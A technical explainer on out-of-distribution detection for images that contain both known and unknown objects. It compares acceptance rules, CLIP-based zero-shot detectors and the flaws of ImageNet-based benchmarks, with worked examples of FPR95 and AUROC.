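# Out-of-distribution detection in images that mix known and unknown objects: definitions and zero-shot methods

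## What does an out-of-distribution detector decide, and why do several objects complicate it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes that a machine-learning system has to handle. When the inputs are images, the detector accepts or rejects each one. If a photograph shows a stretcher with people around it, and the system's classes include "stretcher" but not "person", it is unclear whether the detector should accept the photograph.

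The classes on the list are the in-distribution (ID) classes. An object that belongs to none of them is an out-of-distribution (OOD) object, and a photograph with at least one object of each kind is a mixed image. The usual definitions don't cover mixed images. In *NegRefine* (2025), for instance, an image is ID if it belongs to one of the listed classes and OOD otherwise, which works as long as every image belongs to exactly one class. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires that the ID and OOD labels share no members. "Stretcher" and "person" meet that requirement, but both can describe the same photograph, so separating the labels doesn't separate the images.

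Photographs that mix known and unknown objects are common. ImageNet, the basis of many vision benchmarks, has about 1.4 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and almost none of those categories are kinds of people. Yet *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports that 17% of the pictures show at least one face, and that in 106 categories more than half do.

One solution is to judge each object instead of the whole image. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) distinguishes image-level detection, which gives one verdict per image, from object-level detection, which gives one verdict for each object that an object detector finds. Object-level detection accepts the stretcher and rejects the people, instead of giving a single yes or no for all of them.

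### Two uses that pull in different directions

Whether the detector should accept the stretcher image depends on what the user needs. *Zero-Shot In-Distribution Detection in Multi-Object Settings Using Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) considers dataset building, where a team downloads photographs in bulk and runs a detector to remove the irrelevant ones before annotation. If the team is after a rare class, or an ethically inappropriate class of which it must not miss an instance, it wants the detector to accept an image of a stretcher even when people stand next to it. If the detector rejected the image, someone would have to search the discarded photographs by hand to find it.

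The older use is to guard a classifier after deployment. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, describe the detector as a "safeguard". An ordinary classifier has to give every image one of its labels, and the detector holds back the images that no label fits. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system, which should alert the driver to an unidentified obstacle instead of labelling it as an ordinary object. A road scene with a familiar car and an unfamiliar obstacle is also a mixed image, and accepting it because of the car would defeat the detector's purpose. Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs are also a concern in medicine, and Islam, Panambur and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, recently tested detectors on tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain scans. Such different needs call for different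 explicit rules for mixed images.

### A score and a threshold

Whatever the rule, nearly all detectors compute a number S(x) for each image x and accept x if S(x) is at least a threshold γ. A good function S gives high numbers to ID images and low numbers to OOD images.

A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so the scores need not be trustworthy probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the simplest score available, the probability that a classifier assigns to its own top answer. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, this probability averaged 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. Even so, when a real digit was paired at random with a noise image, the digit had the higher score about nine times out of ten.

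Two measures describe how good the ordering is. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no fixed threshold. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it is the probability that a randomly drawn ID image scores higher than a randomly drawn OOD image, with ties counting half (*In or Out?*, 2023). Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

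Suppose that a detector gives these invented scores to ten ID and ten OOD images:

| Images | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.70, 0.62, 0.40 |
| OOD | 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.38, 0.33, 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.10 |

Accepting nine of the ten ID images would give only 90%, below the required 95%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.40 to accept all ten. Four of the ten OOD images score above 0.40, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 100 possible ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The top seven ID images score higher than all ten OOD images, which accounts for 70 pairs. The ID image at 0.70 scores higher than nine OOD images, the one at 0.62 higher than eight, and the one at 0.40 higher than six. The total is 93 pairs, so AUROC is 93%.

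A single low-scoring ID image can affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. If the last ID image had scored 0.65 instead of 0.40, the threshold would rise to 0.62 and FPR95 would halve to 20%, while AUROC would rise only to 95%. In a test that counts mixed images as ID, the lowest-scoring ID images may well be those in which the known object is small or partly hidden.

Both measures also require every test image to be labelled ID or OOD beforehand. Suppose the OOD image that scores 0.75 is the stretcher photograph, labelled OOD because of the people. Someone who wants to find every stretcher would label it ID instead. That leaves eleven ID and nine OOD images. Three of the nine OOD images pass the threshold, and the ID image scores higher in 95 of the 99 pairs. FPR95 improves from 40% to 33% and AUROC from 93% to 96%, although no score has changed.

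Neither figure measures what share of the accepted images are wanted. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that plain accuracy misleads when one kind of image is much more common, since a detector that rejects everything can then score very well. They add that AUROC is not ideal in that situation either. If 1,000 of 100,000 scraped photographs show a wanted class, a detector with an FPR95 of 40% would keep 950 of them along with 39,600 unwanted ones. It would still spare the annotators more than half of the work, which may be enough for someone building a dataset.

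### How CLIP compares a photograph with a class name

Detectors once needed a classifier trained on pictures of the ID classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that made it possible to start from the names of the classes instead. CLIP has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Both vectors lie in one shared space, so a program can compare them directly.

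The comparison uses cosine similarity. For an image vector v and a text vector t it is

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖),

the dot product divided by the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Radford and colleagues trained the encoders on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of N pairs, which gives N² combinations of an image and a text. Training raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the other N² − N combinations. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had to match its own text better than tens of thousands of others.

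To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the text whose vector lies closest to the image's. The sentence around the class name, called a prompt, helps because single words rarely accompany images in the training data. Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. A bare name can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which names both a machine and a bird in ImageNet. With good prompts, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million training pictures.

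A function named softmax then turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. With similarities s₁ to s_K for K class names, class k receives

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)].

The divisor τ is the temperature, and a small τ exaggerates the differences between similarities. Suppose the list is "cat", "dog" and "stretcher", and a photograph of a cat has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed in training, "cat" receives 99.7%. At τ = 1 it receives 34.9%, barely more than the third it would get if all three similarities were equal.

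Suppose a photograph of a tree has similarities of 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17 to the same three names, none of which fits. Softmax still divides 100% among those names, and the result depends only on the gaps between similarities, not their overall level. At τ = 0.01, "cat" gets 67%. Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* that CLIP as it stands will match any image to one of the given labels, however irrelevant. To reject the tree, a detector has to turn the similarities into a score and set a threshold.

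### What "zero-shot" means

In zero-shot OOD detection, the user supplies the names of the ID classes but no ID images. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, apply this condition to both training and use. Under their definition, a method can train on an unrelated dataset and still count as zero-shot.

CLIP's classification can be called zero-shot even if its training data included the classes. In older computer vision, zero-shot learning usually meant recognising categories absent from training, but Radford and colleagues deliberately widened the term to cover unfamiliar datasets. The older meaning does not fit CLIP because they searched for its training image-text pairs with 500,000 queries, which included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet draws its categories. CLIP was therefore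 very probably trained on captioned pictures of stretchers and people.

"Out-of-distribution" therefore has an unusual meaning here. Ming and colleagues define ID and OOD by the task's list of names, and explicitly not by the pre-training data. A person is OOD in the stretcher photograph because the user left "person" off the list, and adding the word would make the same person ID without any change to CLIP. This definition suits users who can write down what they want, and anyone can check it. *OODBench* (2026) also finds that "absent from the training set" no longer works as a definition for models of this kind, but it uses a different replacement, which counts objects that fit poorly with the main scene, among other things, as OOD. By that standard, a stretcher on a beach might be OOD even with "stretcher" on the list.

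Class names alone are not enough for a detector to work well on every kind of image. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, tumours in lymph nodes and German traffic signs. *COOkeD* (2025) reports that, on texture images, zero-shot CLIP was also very poor at detecting unknown classes close to the known ones, and that a small network trained on such images did much better.

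### From supplied names to ID names only

The first CLIP-based detectors relied on the names of OOD classes as well as ID classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave CLIP both sets of names, applied softmax to the combined list and used the total share of the ID names as the score. With the 100 everyday classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset as ID and the ten similar classes of CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC was 69.49% with the ID names alone and 94.68% with the OOD names added. When the unknown images were house numbers, which look nothing like the known classes, the ID names alone gave 93.05%, and adding the single word "number" raised this to 99.67%. This approach assumes that the user can name the unknown classes in advance, which Esmaeilpour and colleagues called impractical. Their method, ZOC, asks the user only for the ID names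 and uses a text generator to propose further candidate names for each image. A year later, Ming and colleagues dropped the extra names. Their method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), uses the largest softmax value among the ID names as its score, and it averaged 91.49% AUROC with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID. MCM computes this score from a single vector that represents the whole photograph, including both the stretcher and the people.

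## When should an image with known and unknown objects be accepted?

We can judge MCM's score for the stretcher photograph only after deciding whether the photograph should be accepted. Three rules base this decision on what the image contains, and a fourth bases it on a classifier's prediction for the image.

### Rules about the contents of the image

Let O(x) be the set of object classes in image x, and let Y be the set of ID classes. For the stretcher photograph, O(x) = {stretcher, person}, and Y contains "stretcher" but not "person".

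The any-ID rule accepts x if the two sets have at least one class in common:

O(x) ∩ Y ≠ ∅.

The all-ID rule accepts x if it shows at least one object and every object in it belongs to an ID class:

O(x) ≠ ∅ and O(x) ⊆ Y.

Without the first condition the rule would accept a blank image, since the empty set is a subset of every set.

The dominant-object rule accepts x if its main object belongs to an ID class. If d(x) is the class of the main object, the condition is d(x) ∈ Y. The main object here is the one that covers the most pixels, although a user might prefer the one in focus or nearest the centre.

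The three rules are nested. If every object in an image is ID, then so is the main one, and if the main object is ID, then the image contains at least one ID object. Hence

{images accepted by all-ID} ⊆ {accepted by dominant-object} ⊆ {accepted by any-ID}.

All three rules accept images that show only ID objects and reject images that show none. They differ only on mixed images. The any-ID rule accepts all of these, the all-ID rule rejects all of them, and the dominant-object rule accepts only some of them.

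A user can also choose a rule between all-ID and any-ID. Let a(x) be the area of the ID objects in image x divided by the area of all its objects. The rule accepts x if a(x) is at least a minimum share θ. At θ = 100% this is the all-ID rule, and as θ shrinks towards zero it becomes the any-ID rule. Raising θ can remove images from the accepted set but never add them. A team that wants mixed images, but not those where ID objects make up only a tiny share of the object area, might set θ at 5%.

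When an image contains two objects, the dominant-object rule is equivalent to setting θ = 50%, except in ties. With three objects, the two rules can disagree. Suppose a known dog takes up 40% of the object area and two unknown animals take up 30% each. The dominant-object rule accepts the image because the dog is the main object, but a minimum known share of 50% rejects it. If the large animal is unknown and the two smaller ones are known dogs, the dominant-object rule rejects the image and the 50% minimum accepts it.

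### A rule about the model's answer

Someone who uses a detector to guard a classifier cares mostly about whether the classifier is right, and several groups have proposed using that to define which images to accept. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, accept an image if the deployed classifier predicts its true class and reject it otherwise. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call the set of inputs on which a network is correct its scope, and they want a monitor to reject everything outside it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, would keep an image when the model's prediction meets human expectations, which they take from human annotators' labels.

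Their reasons come from images with a single object. As Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is easier to check whether the classifier still predicts "cat" than to decide at which brightness a cat stops being in-distribution. Classifiers also get some ordinary in-distribution images wrong, and the usual evaluation penalises a detector for rejecting them.

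The choice of definition can change which detector looks better. Zhu and colleagues compared the plain top-answer probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients. The plain probability's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when they counted all of ImageNet's validation images as ID, but 16.55% better when they counted only the correctly classified ones.

For mixed images the condition f(x) = y runs into a difficulty, because it presupposes one true class per image. The true class of the stretcher photograph could be "stretcher" or "person". If the annotator wrote "person", the rule rejects the photograph whatever the classifier answers, since "person" is not one of its labels. A natural extension is to accept x if the answer names something that is really there:

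f(x) ∈ O(x).

We call this the usable-answer rule. Because the classifier can only answer with a class in Y, every image that passes this rule contains an ID object and so also passes the any-ID rule. The two rules are equivalent for a classifier that never makes a mistake on images with an ID object. Neither the usable-answer rule nor the all-ID rule implies the other. For example, an image containing only a dog passes the all-ID rule but fails the usable-answer rule if the classifier labels the dog a stretcher.

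The extension also changes Guérin and colleagues' conclusion that rejecting an image of a novel class never discards a correct answer. They reason that the model cannot be correct about a class it doesn't have. Their conclusion holds when the image shows only the novel object. But if a photograph shows a stretcher with people around it, a classifier that answers "stretcher" is correct, and a detector that rejects the photograph because of the people discards that correct answer.

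An older, looser definition covers both concerns. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) suggests that OOD detection should find samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Cannot" refers to the model's competence, as in the usable-answer rule, and "does not want to" refers to the user's list. CLIP can recognise many things that are not on the list, so Miyai and colleagues set this definition aside for CLIP in their 2024 survey. Competence and membership of the list may also need separate scores. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) works out the optimal strategy for a classifier that can refuse to answer, and contrasts it with existing OOD methods, which output a single uncertainty score.

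### Six test images

Suppose that Y = {dog, orange, stretcher} and that f always answers with one of these three names. Leaving aside floors, walls and sky, the four rules give these verdicts:

| Image | Any-ID | Dominant-object | All-ID | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog alone | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept if f answers "dog" |
| A stretcher with a smaller-looking person beside it | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept if f answers "stretcher" |
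| Oranges far behind a large flying fox | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept if f answers "orange" |
| A person alone | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| A dog lying on a stretcher | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept if f answers "dog" or "stretcher" |
| A mug with a picture of a dog on it | Accept if a pictured dog counts as a dog | Reject | Reject | Accept if a pictured dog counts and f answers "dog" |

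*In or Out?* describes how two classifiers trained on ImageNet handled a real photograph of a flying fox with oranges, which a standard benchmark labels OOD. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, but "flying fox" is not. The stronger classifier, a Vision Transformer, recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the detector's threshold. The weaker one, a ResNet-50, predicted "squirrel monkey" with so little confidence that the detector rejected the image.

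Under the any-ID rule, the first outcome is right and the second is wrong. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) takes this view and objects that the benchmark penalises the better model. The dominant-object and all-ID rules reverse both judgements. Under the usable-answer rule, both outcomes are right, since one classifier's answer was true and the other's was false. A stricter user who doesn't find "orange" a useful answer for a picture of a large bat could require f(x) = d(x), so that the answer has to name the main object.

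The image of a dog on a stretcher passes all three rules about contents, even if the scene is strange. O(x) lists only which classes are present, not how they are arranged, so no rule built from O(x) and Y can distinguish a dog lying on a stretcher from a dog standing next to one.

Researchers disagree about whether an unusual combination should count against an image. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, treat several known labels at once as a sign that an image is ID. Their classifier gives each label i its own output zᵢ, which is high if it detects that class, and their score, JointEnergy, is a sum over all the labels:

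S(x) = log(1 + exp(z₁)) + … + log(1 + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the output is 3 for a class that is present and −3 for one that is absent. With the three classes of the table, a person alone scores 0.15, a dog alone scores 3.15, and a dog on a stretcher scores 6.15, the highest of the three even though the scene is odd. A dog with a person beside it still scores 3.15 if the person doesn't change the outputs, so the score suits the any-ID rule.

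*CMOOD* (Liu, Nian and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite view, that novel combinations of known concepts could be valid OOD cases. But it gives no rule for deciding which combinations are novel, and the difficult unknowns it illustrates are mostly look-alikes, such as an okapi when "giraffe" is a known class.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, address a similar problem within a single object. A cup can have parts that resemble those of a basket, so a method that checks each part separately may accept the cup when only "basket" is known. They add a second score for whether the parts fit together, computed by comparison with a small set of ID examples.

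A whole-scene version would need similar information about which objects normally appear together. A list of 1,000 class names has 499,500 possible pairs, and a detector can't determine from the names alone which pairs are unusual.

Under the any-ID rule, whether to accept the mug depends on whether a picture of a dog counts as a dog. Existing test sets tend to count pictures. Zhu and colleagues use ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, graffiti, sketches and other art that keeps the ImageNet labels, so a painted dog is labelled as a dog. Averly and Chao would also accept a sketch of a dog if the model classifies it correctly. But the depicted animal is usually the subject of those images, whereas the dog on the mug decorates another object. *In or Out?* avoids such decisions in NINCO, its own test set of OOD images, by leaving out photographs where it was unclear whether an ID object was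 visible.

The convention makes no difference to the dominant-object and all-ID rules here, because the mug is unknown. If the user adds "mug" to Y, all three rules about contents accept the image, whether or not the picture counts. Adding a name to Y can never make one of these three rules reject an image that it used to accept. It can make the usable-answer rule do so, because a classifier that used to answer "stretcher" correctly may answer "sofa" once "sofa" is available.

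### Which rules researchers use

Researchers who state a rule for images with several objects usually choose any-ID. Wang and colleagues count an input as OOD only if it contains none of the ID labels. *In or Out?* uses the same definition and specifies that an OOD image may contain no ID class, "not even in the background". NINCO excludes every photograph in which an ID object is at least partly visible.

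*NegRefine* takes the same position less directly. It treats rejecting a photograph of a bee on a flower as an error when "bee" is on the list of known classes and the flower is not.

The paper that introduced GL-MCM, a detector that matches both the whole image and its regions to class names, changed its definition of an in-distribution (ID) image between versions. The 2023 version presented "zero-shot in-distribution detection", a new task for collecting datasets. It used the any-ID rule, under which an image with an ID object was ID even if it also showed out-of-distribution (OOD) objects.

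The 2025 version, *GL-MCM* by Miyai, Yu and colleagues, no longer presents a separate task. Its title refers to OOD detection, and the paper states that whether to accept a mixed image "depends on downstream tasks and the user's needs". Users can adjust a weight, λ, to suit those needs.

The 2025 version offers a narrower choice than this wording suggests. According to that version, a small λ favours images with a dominant ID object and a large λ favours images with both ID and OOD objects. The choice therefore ranges from the dominant-object rule to the any-ID rule and excludes the all-ID rule.

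The tests on multi-object images also still follow the 2023 definition. For one of them, Miyai, Yu and colleagues divided the 80 annotated classes of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into 60 ID classes and 20 OOD classes. They chose 5,000 images that each show objects of one ID class together with at least one OOD object, and counted all of them as ID. "Dog" is an ID class and "person" is an OOD class, so the detector should accept an image of a dog with its owner. These tests don't show how well a method would work for a user who needs such images rejected.

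None of these papers adopts the all-ID rule for whole images. That rule reflects the worry that a single unknown object may matter a great deal, which is the main concern of object-level detection. For example, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) tests, for each box that an object detector draws, the hypothesis that the box covers an object of an ID class.

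### Collecting stretchers and watching a road

The strongest case for the any-ID rule is a search for a rare class. According to *GL-MCM*, most images in ImageNet's "stretcher" category include people. An all-ID search for stretchers would discard most of these images and keep mainly atypical ones, such as a catalogue photograph of an empty stretcher. A recogniser trained on the remaining images would have few examples of stretchers in use. If the any-ID rule wrongly accepts a photograph, however, an annotator can reject it at a glance.

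The usable-answer rule does not suit this job. The classifier that the dataset is meant to train doesn't exist yet, and CLIP does no harm if it mistakes a stretcher for an orange, because a person will label the image anyway. In its discussion of limitations, *GL-MCM* similarly argues that separating ID from OOD images saves annotators work even if the method can't classify the ID images well.

The any-ID rule becomes less useful as the list of ID classes grows. Suppose each class appears in 0.2% of scraped photographs, independently of the others. With ten classes the rule accepts 2% of the photographs, and with 1,000 classes it accepts 86%. Real classes are neither equally common nor independent, but *In or Out?* observes that ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover a fair portion of what general image datasets contain. The argument from rare classes therefore supports the any-ID rule for short,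 specific lists, but it is much weaker for a list that includes most everyday objects.

On a road the any-ID rule is plainly wrong, since almost every street scene contains a familiar car. The all-ID rule would catch an unfamiliar obstacle in the lane, but it would also reject a scene because of a statue in a park or a plastic bag on the pavement. A driver who got an alert for each of these would soon stop paying attention. The driver needs to know where the unknown object is and whether the car is about to hit it, which one verdict for the whole image cannot convey. The road example therefore supports judging objects separately, although people might use it to defend the all-ID rule.

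An object-level method could judge every box correctly and still miss an unknown object that has no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that developers train object detectors to locate the ID classes and to ignore other objects along with the background. Such a detector may label an unknown object as a known class or draw no box at all. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) points out that a missing box leaves the rest of the system with nothing to act on and no sign that anything is wrong.

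Turning the verdicts on boxes back into one verdict on the image also multiplies errors. Lee and colleagues' test comes with a bound on the false-alarm rate for each box, meaning the chance that it flags a known object as unknown. Suppose the rate is 5% and a street scene contains ten known objects and nothing else. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

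and under the all-ID rule one false alarm is enough to reject the scene. To keep the rate for such scenes at 5%, the rate per box would have to be about 0.5%.

The any-ID rule has the opposite problem of wrongly accepting crowded images. If the system mistakes each unknown object for a known one 5% of the time, it wrongly accepts 40% of images that show ten unknown objects. Neither rule works well on crowded images unless the system classifies single objects very reliably.

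### What a person has to know to apply each rule

To apply the any-ID rule, a person needs to know only which members of Y are in the image. The all-ID rule requires them to check every object, because any object they overlook might be a reason to reject the image.

The effort needed to judge a single image also depends on the verdict. Under the any-ID rule, finding one known object, such as a dog, is enough to accept the image, but rejecting it requires checking that no class on the list is present. Under the all-ID rule, one unknown object is enough to reject the image, and accepting it requires accounting for everything in the picture.

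Taken literally, the all-ID rule rejects almost every photograph. The dog alone in the table is standing on a floor, perhaps in front of a wall, and neither "floor" nor "wall" is in Y. To get the verdict that the table gives, someone has to write a second list B of background classes to ignore, and change the rule to

O(x) ∩ Y ≠ ∅ and O(x) ⊆ Y ∪ B.

The first half has to be stricter than before, because if the image only had to contain something, a photograph of an empty sky would now be accepted.

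The second list could be extended indefinitely. Besides sky, wall, floor and grass, it would need the dog's collar and lead, its shadow and the skirting board behind it, and any omission can cause a rejection. What counts as background also depends on the task. Someone who sorts landscapes might put sky on the first list, though it is background to someone who sorts dogs. ImageNet has "seashore" and "lakeshore" among its classes, and *In or Out?* mentions a source dataset in which "sky" is a category with its own images.

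This is especially awkward for zero-shot detection, which is meant to need only the first list. Using an object detector doesn't solve this, since it may miss the objects it wasn't trained to find. If it misses the person next to the stretcher, the any-ID verdict stays the same, but the all-ID verdict changes from reject to accept.

Test data have the same limitation. MS-COCO's annotations can show that a photograph contains a dog, but not that it contains nothing unknown, because the 80 classes leave out objects such as lamps and shoes. A researcher can compute any-ID labels directly from such annotations, but would need people to mark every object in the images to test the all-ID rule properly.

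The any-ID rule still takes work. *In or Out?* inspected each of NINCO's 5,879 images by hand. Because 1,000 class names are hard to remember, each image was shown with the five ID classes that a Vision Transformer ranked most likely. The paper also had to decide where classes end. For example, ImageNet's "orangutan" class also carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, which leaves it unclear whether the Sumatran orangutan belongs to the class, and the paper decided that it could not count as OOD. The all-ID rule requires the same decisions about Y and more about everything else.

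The minimum-share rule also has the inventory problem, because its denominator is the area of all objects. Dividing by the area of the whole image avoids this, since a person then has to outline only the ID objects. But the new ratio can't express the all-ID rule, because a dog may fill a tenth of the image whether it is alone in a field or next to an OOD boulder.

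## How do benchmarks built around single objects mislead?

Researchers usually test zero-shot detectors on ImageNet without choosing any of these rules. The ID images are the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet-1K, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes. The OOD images come from four other collections that Rui Huang and Yixuan Li used together in 2021: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The iNaturalist part has 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species. SUN and Places both contain scenes, and the Places part has about 10,000 photographs of 50 kinds of scene. Textures has 5,640 pictures of 47 patterns, such as stripes and honeycombs. Ming and colleagues tested MCM this way, and Miyai and colleagues did the same with GL-MCM.

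In this test, a photograph counts as ID or OOD according to the collection it comes from. This assumes that every ImageNet photograph shows only one object, from the photograph's labeled class, and that no photograph from the other four collections shows an object of any ImageNet class, but both assumptions are often false.

### Several objects in one ImageNet photograph

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) explains that ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. They did not ask what else the pictures showed. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes.

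That example comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), in which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and found more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the photographs. They list four earlier efforts that found shares from 11.0% to 21.6%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16%, but also cites a study of 1,000 randomly sampled photographs that found 30.0%.

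Differences in method probably explain much of this spread. Some efforts covered only part of the validation set, 40% in one case, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), which covers 10,000 photographs, annotators picked a label for each distinct object from a short list, because untrained people can't choose among 1,000 classes. They could not record a class missing from the list.

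Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every object they could find. In a photograph of a balloon, the annotators found a minivan and a car wheel so small that only the context made them recognisable. Because the labels depended on how hard each annotator searched, the team switched to labelling objects that stand out at first viewing. They attribute their high share partly to having started with the exhaustive search.

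None of these figures measures the share of mixed images, because the annotators recorded only ImageNet classes. A picture of a desk with a keyboard on it has two labels but perhaps no unknown object, while a picture of a stretcher surrounded by people has one label even though the people are unknown objects. Probably at least 17% of ImageNet pictures are mixed, since that is the share that show a face.

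Asking whether a class is present applies the any-ID rule, so ImageNet's ID labels remain correct under that rule even when a photograph contains extra objects. The other rules would make many of those labels wrong. Under the all-ID rule, most of the stretcher photographs would be OOD. The dominant-object rule conflicts with many labels because, as Volkov and colleagues point out, the label often doesn't name the most prominent object. In their example, a metal bottle cap is the only ImageNet object in the photograph but isn't what a viewer notices first. They also warn that prominence is subjective.

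Some photographs are wrongly labelled as ID even under the any-ID rule. Volkov and colleagues found no object of any ImageNet class in 3.8% of the validation set, but a later check suggests that this figure is too high. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 2,597 photographs to which the relabelling had assigned no class. They found an ID object in 962 and something clearly outside the 1,000 classes in 655, and could not settle the remaining 980.

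Those 655 photographs, 1.3% of the validation set, slightly distort FPR95. A detector must accept 95% of the 50,000 photographs, so it may reject 2,500. If it correctly gives the 655 the lowest scores, it can reject only 1,845 of the other 49,345, or 3.7% instead of 5%. Its threshold is therefore lower than on a clean set, and more OOD images pass.

### ID objects in the OOD photographs

The assumption that OOD images contain no known objects causes much more error. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random photographs from each of several common OOD collections for objects of ImageNet classes. They found them in 59.5% of the photographs from Places and 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife pictures, but in 25.6% of those from Textures and only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. These percentages exclude unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any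 sample. They did not inspect SUN, but it consists of scenes, like Places, so it may have a similar problem.

They distinguish two kinds of ID contamination. One kind, categorical contamination, occurs when a whole category of the OOD collection falls under an ImageNet class. For example, Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". The Places category "underwater" mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, both of which are ImageNet classes. The largest group in Species is fungi, which largely coincides with ImageNet's class "mushroom".

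Contamination is incidental when the category doesn't overlap with the ID classes but a photograph in it happens to show an ID object. An aeroplane may appear in a picture filed under "sky", or a plate may lie beside a table knife. The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras.

Comparing class names can only remove categorical contamination. An earlier group had already dropped four categories from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because ImageNet has classes for honeycombs and spider webs, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed ID objects. An automatic filter doesn't help much either, since it would have to solve the same problem that the benchmark is meant to test. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein conclude that people must check the images to produce a clean and difficult test set.

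Incidental contamination can make a better model look worse, as with the oranges behind the flying fox. The same thing happened with a photograph of an empty desert road, where both models had a threshold of 38% for the top probability. The Vision Transformer identified a roadside pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted this as a false positive. The ResNet-50 gave no class a probability above the threshold, and the evaluation counted this as a correct rejection.

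The all-ID rule would justify rejecting a flying fox with oranges, but it would still count a hayfield as hay, and it would make the ID label wrong for stretchers photographed with people. The dominant-object rule also conflicts with the labels of the hayfields and the bottle cap. In effect, the standard test applies the any-ID rule to photographs from ImageNet but not to photographs from elsewhere. A picture of a beach with a pier counts as ID if it comes from ImageNet's "pier" class and as OOD if it comes from the "ocean" category of Places.

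### Reading a score on Places

About 59.5% of Places images show an ID object, so a perfect detector under the any-ID rule would accept them all. If it rejected 5% of them, as FPR95 allows for ImageNet's own images, it would still accept 56.5% of Places, which would count as a very poor FPR95. Miyai and colleagues report an FPR95 of 37.62% and an AUROC of 90.63% for GL-MCM on Places, which seems far better.

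To see what such a figure can mean, let a be the share of photographs with an ID object that the detector accepts, and b the share of photographs without one. The reported figure is

R = 0.595a + 0.405b.

Only b is a real false positive rate under the any-ID rule, and a should be high. But R rises with both, so a detector can lower it by missing ID objects. Here are three invented detectors:

| Detector | Accepts, ID object present (a) | Accepts, no ID object (b) | Reported FPR95 (R) |
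|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 5% | 58.5% |
| Second | 60% | 5% | 37.7% |
| Third | 30% | 49% | 37.7% |

The first detector is the best under the any-ID rule but has the worst reported score. The second and third have the same score, although the third is more likely to accept a photograph without an ID object than one with an ID object.

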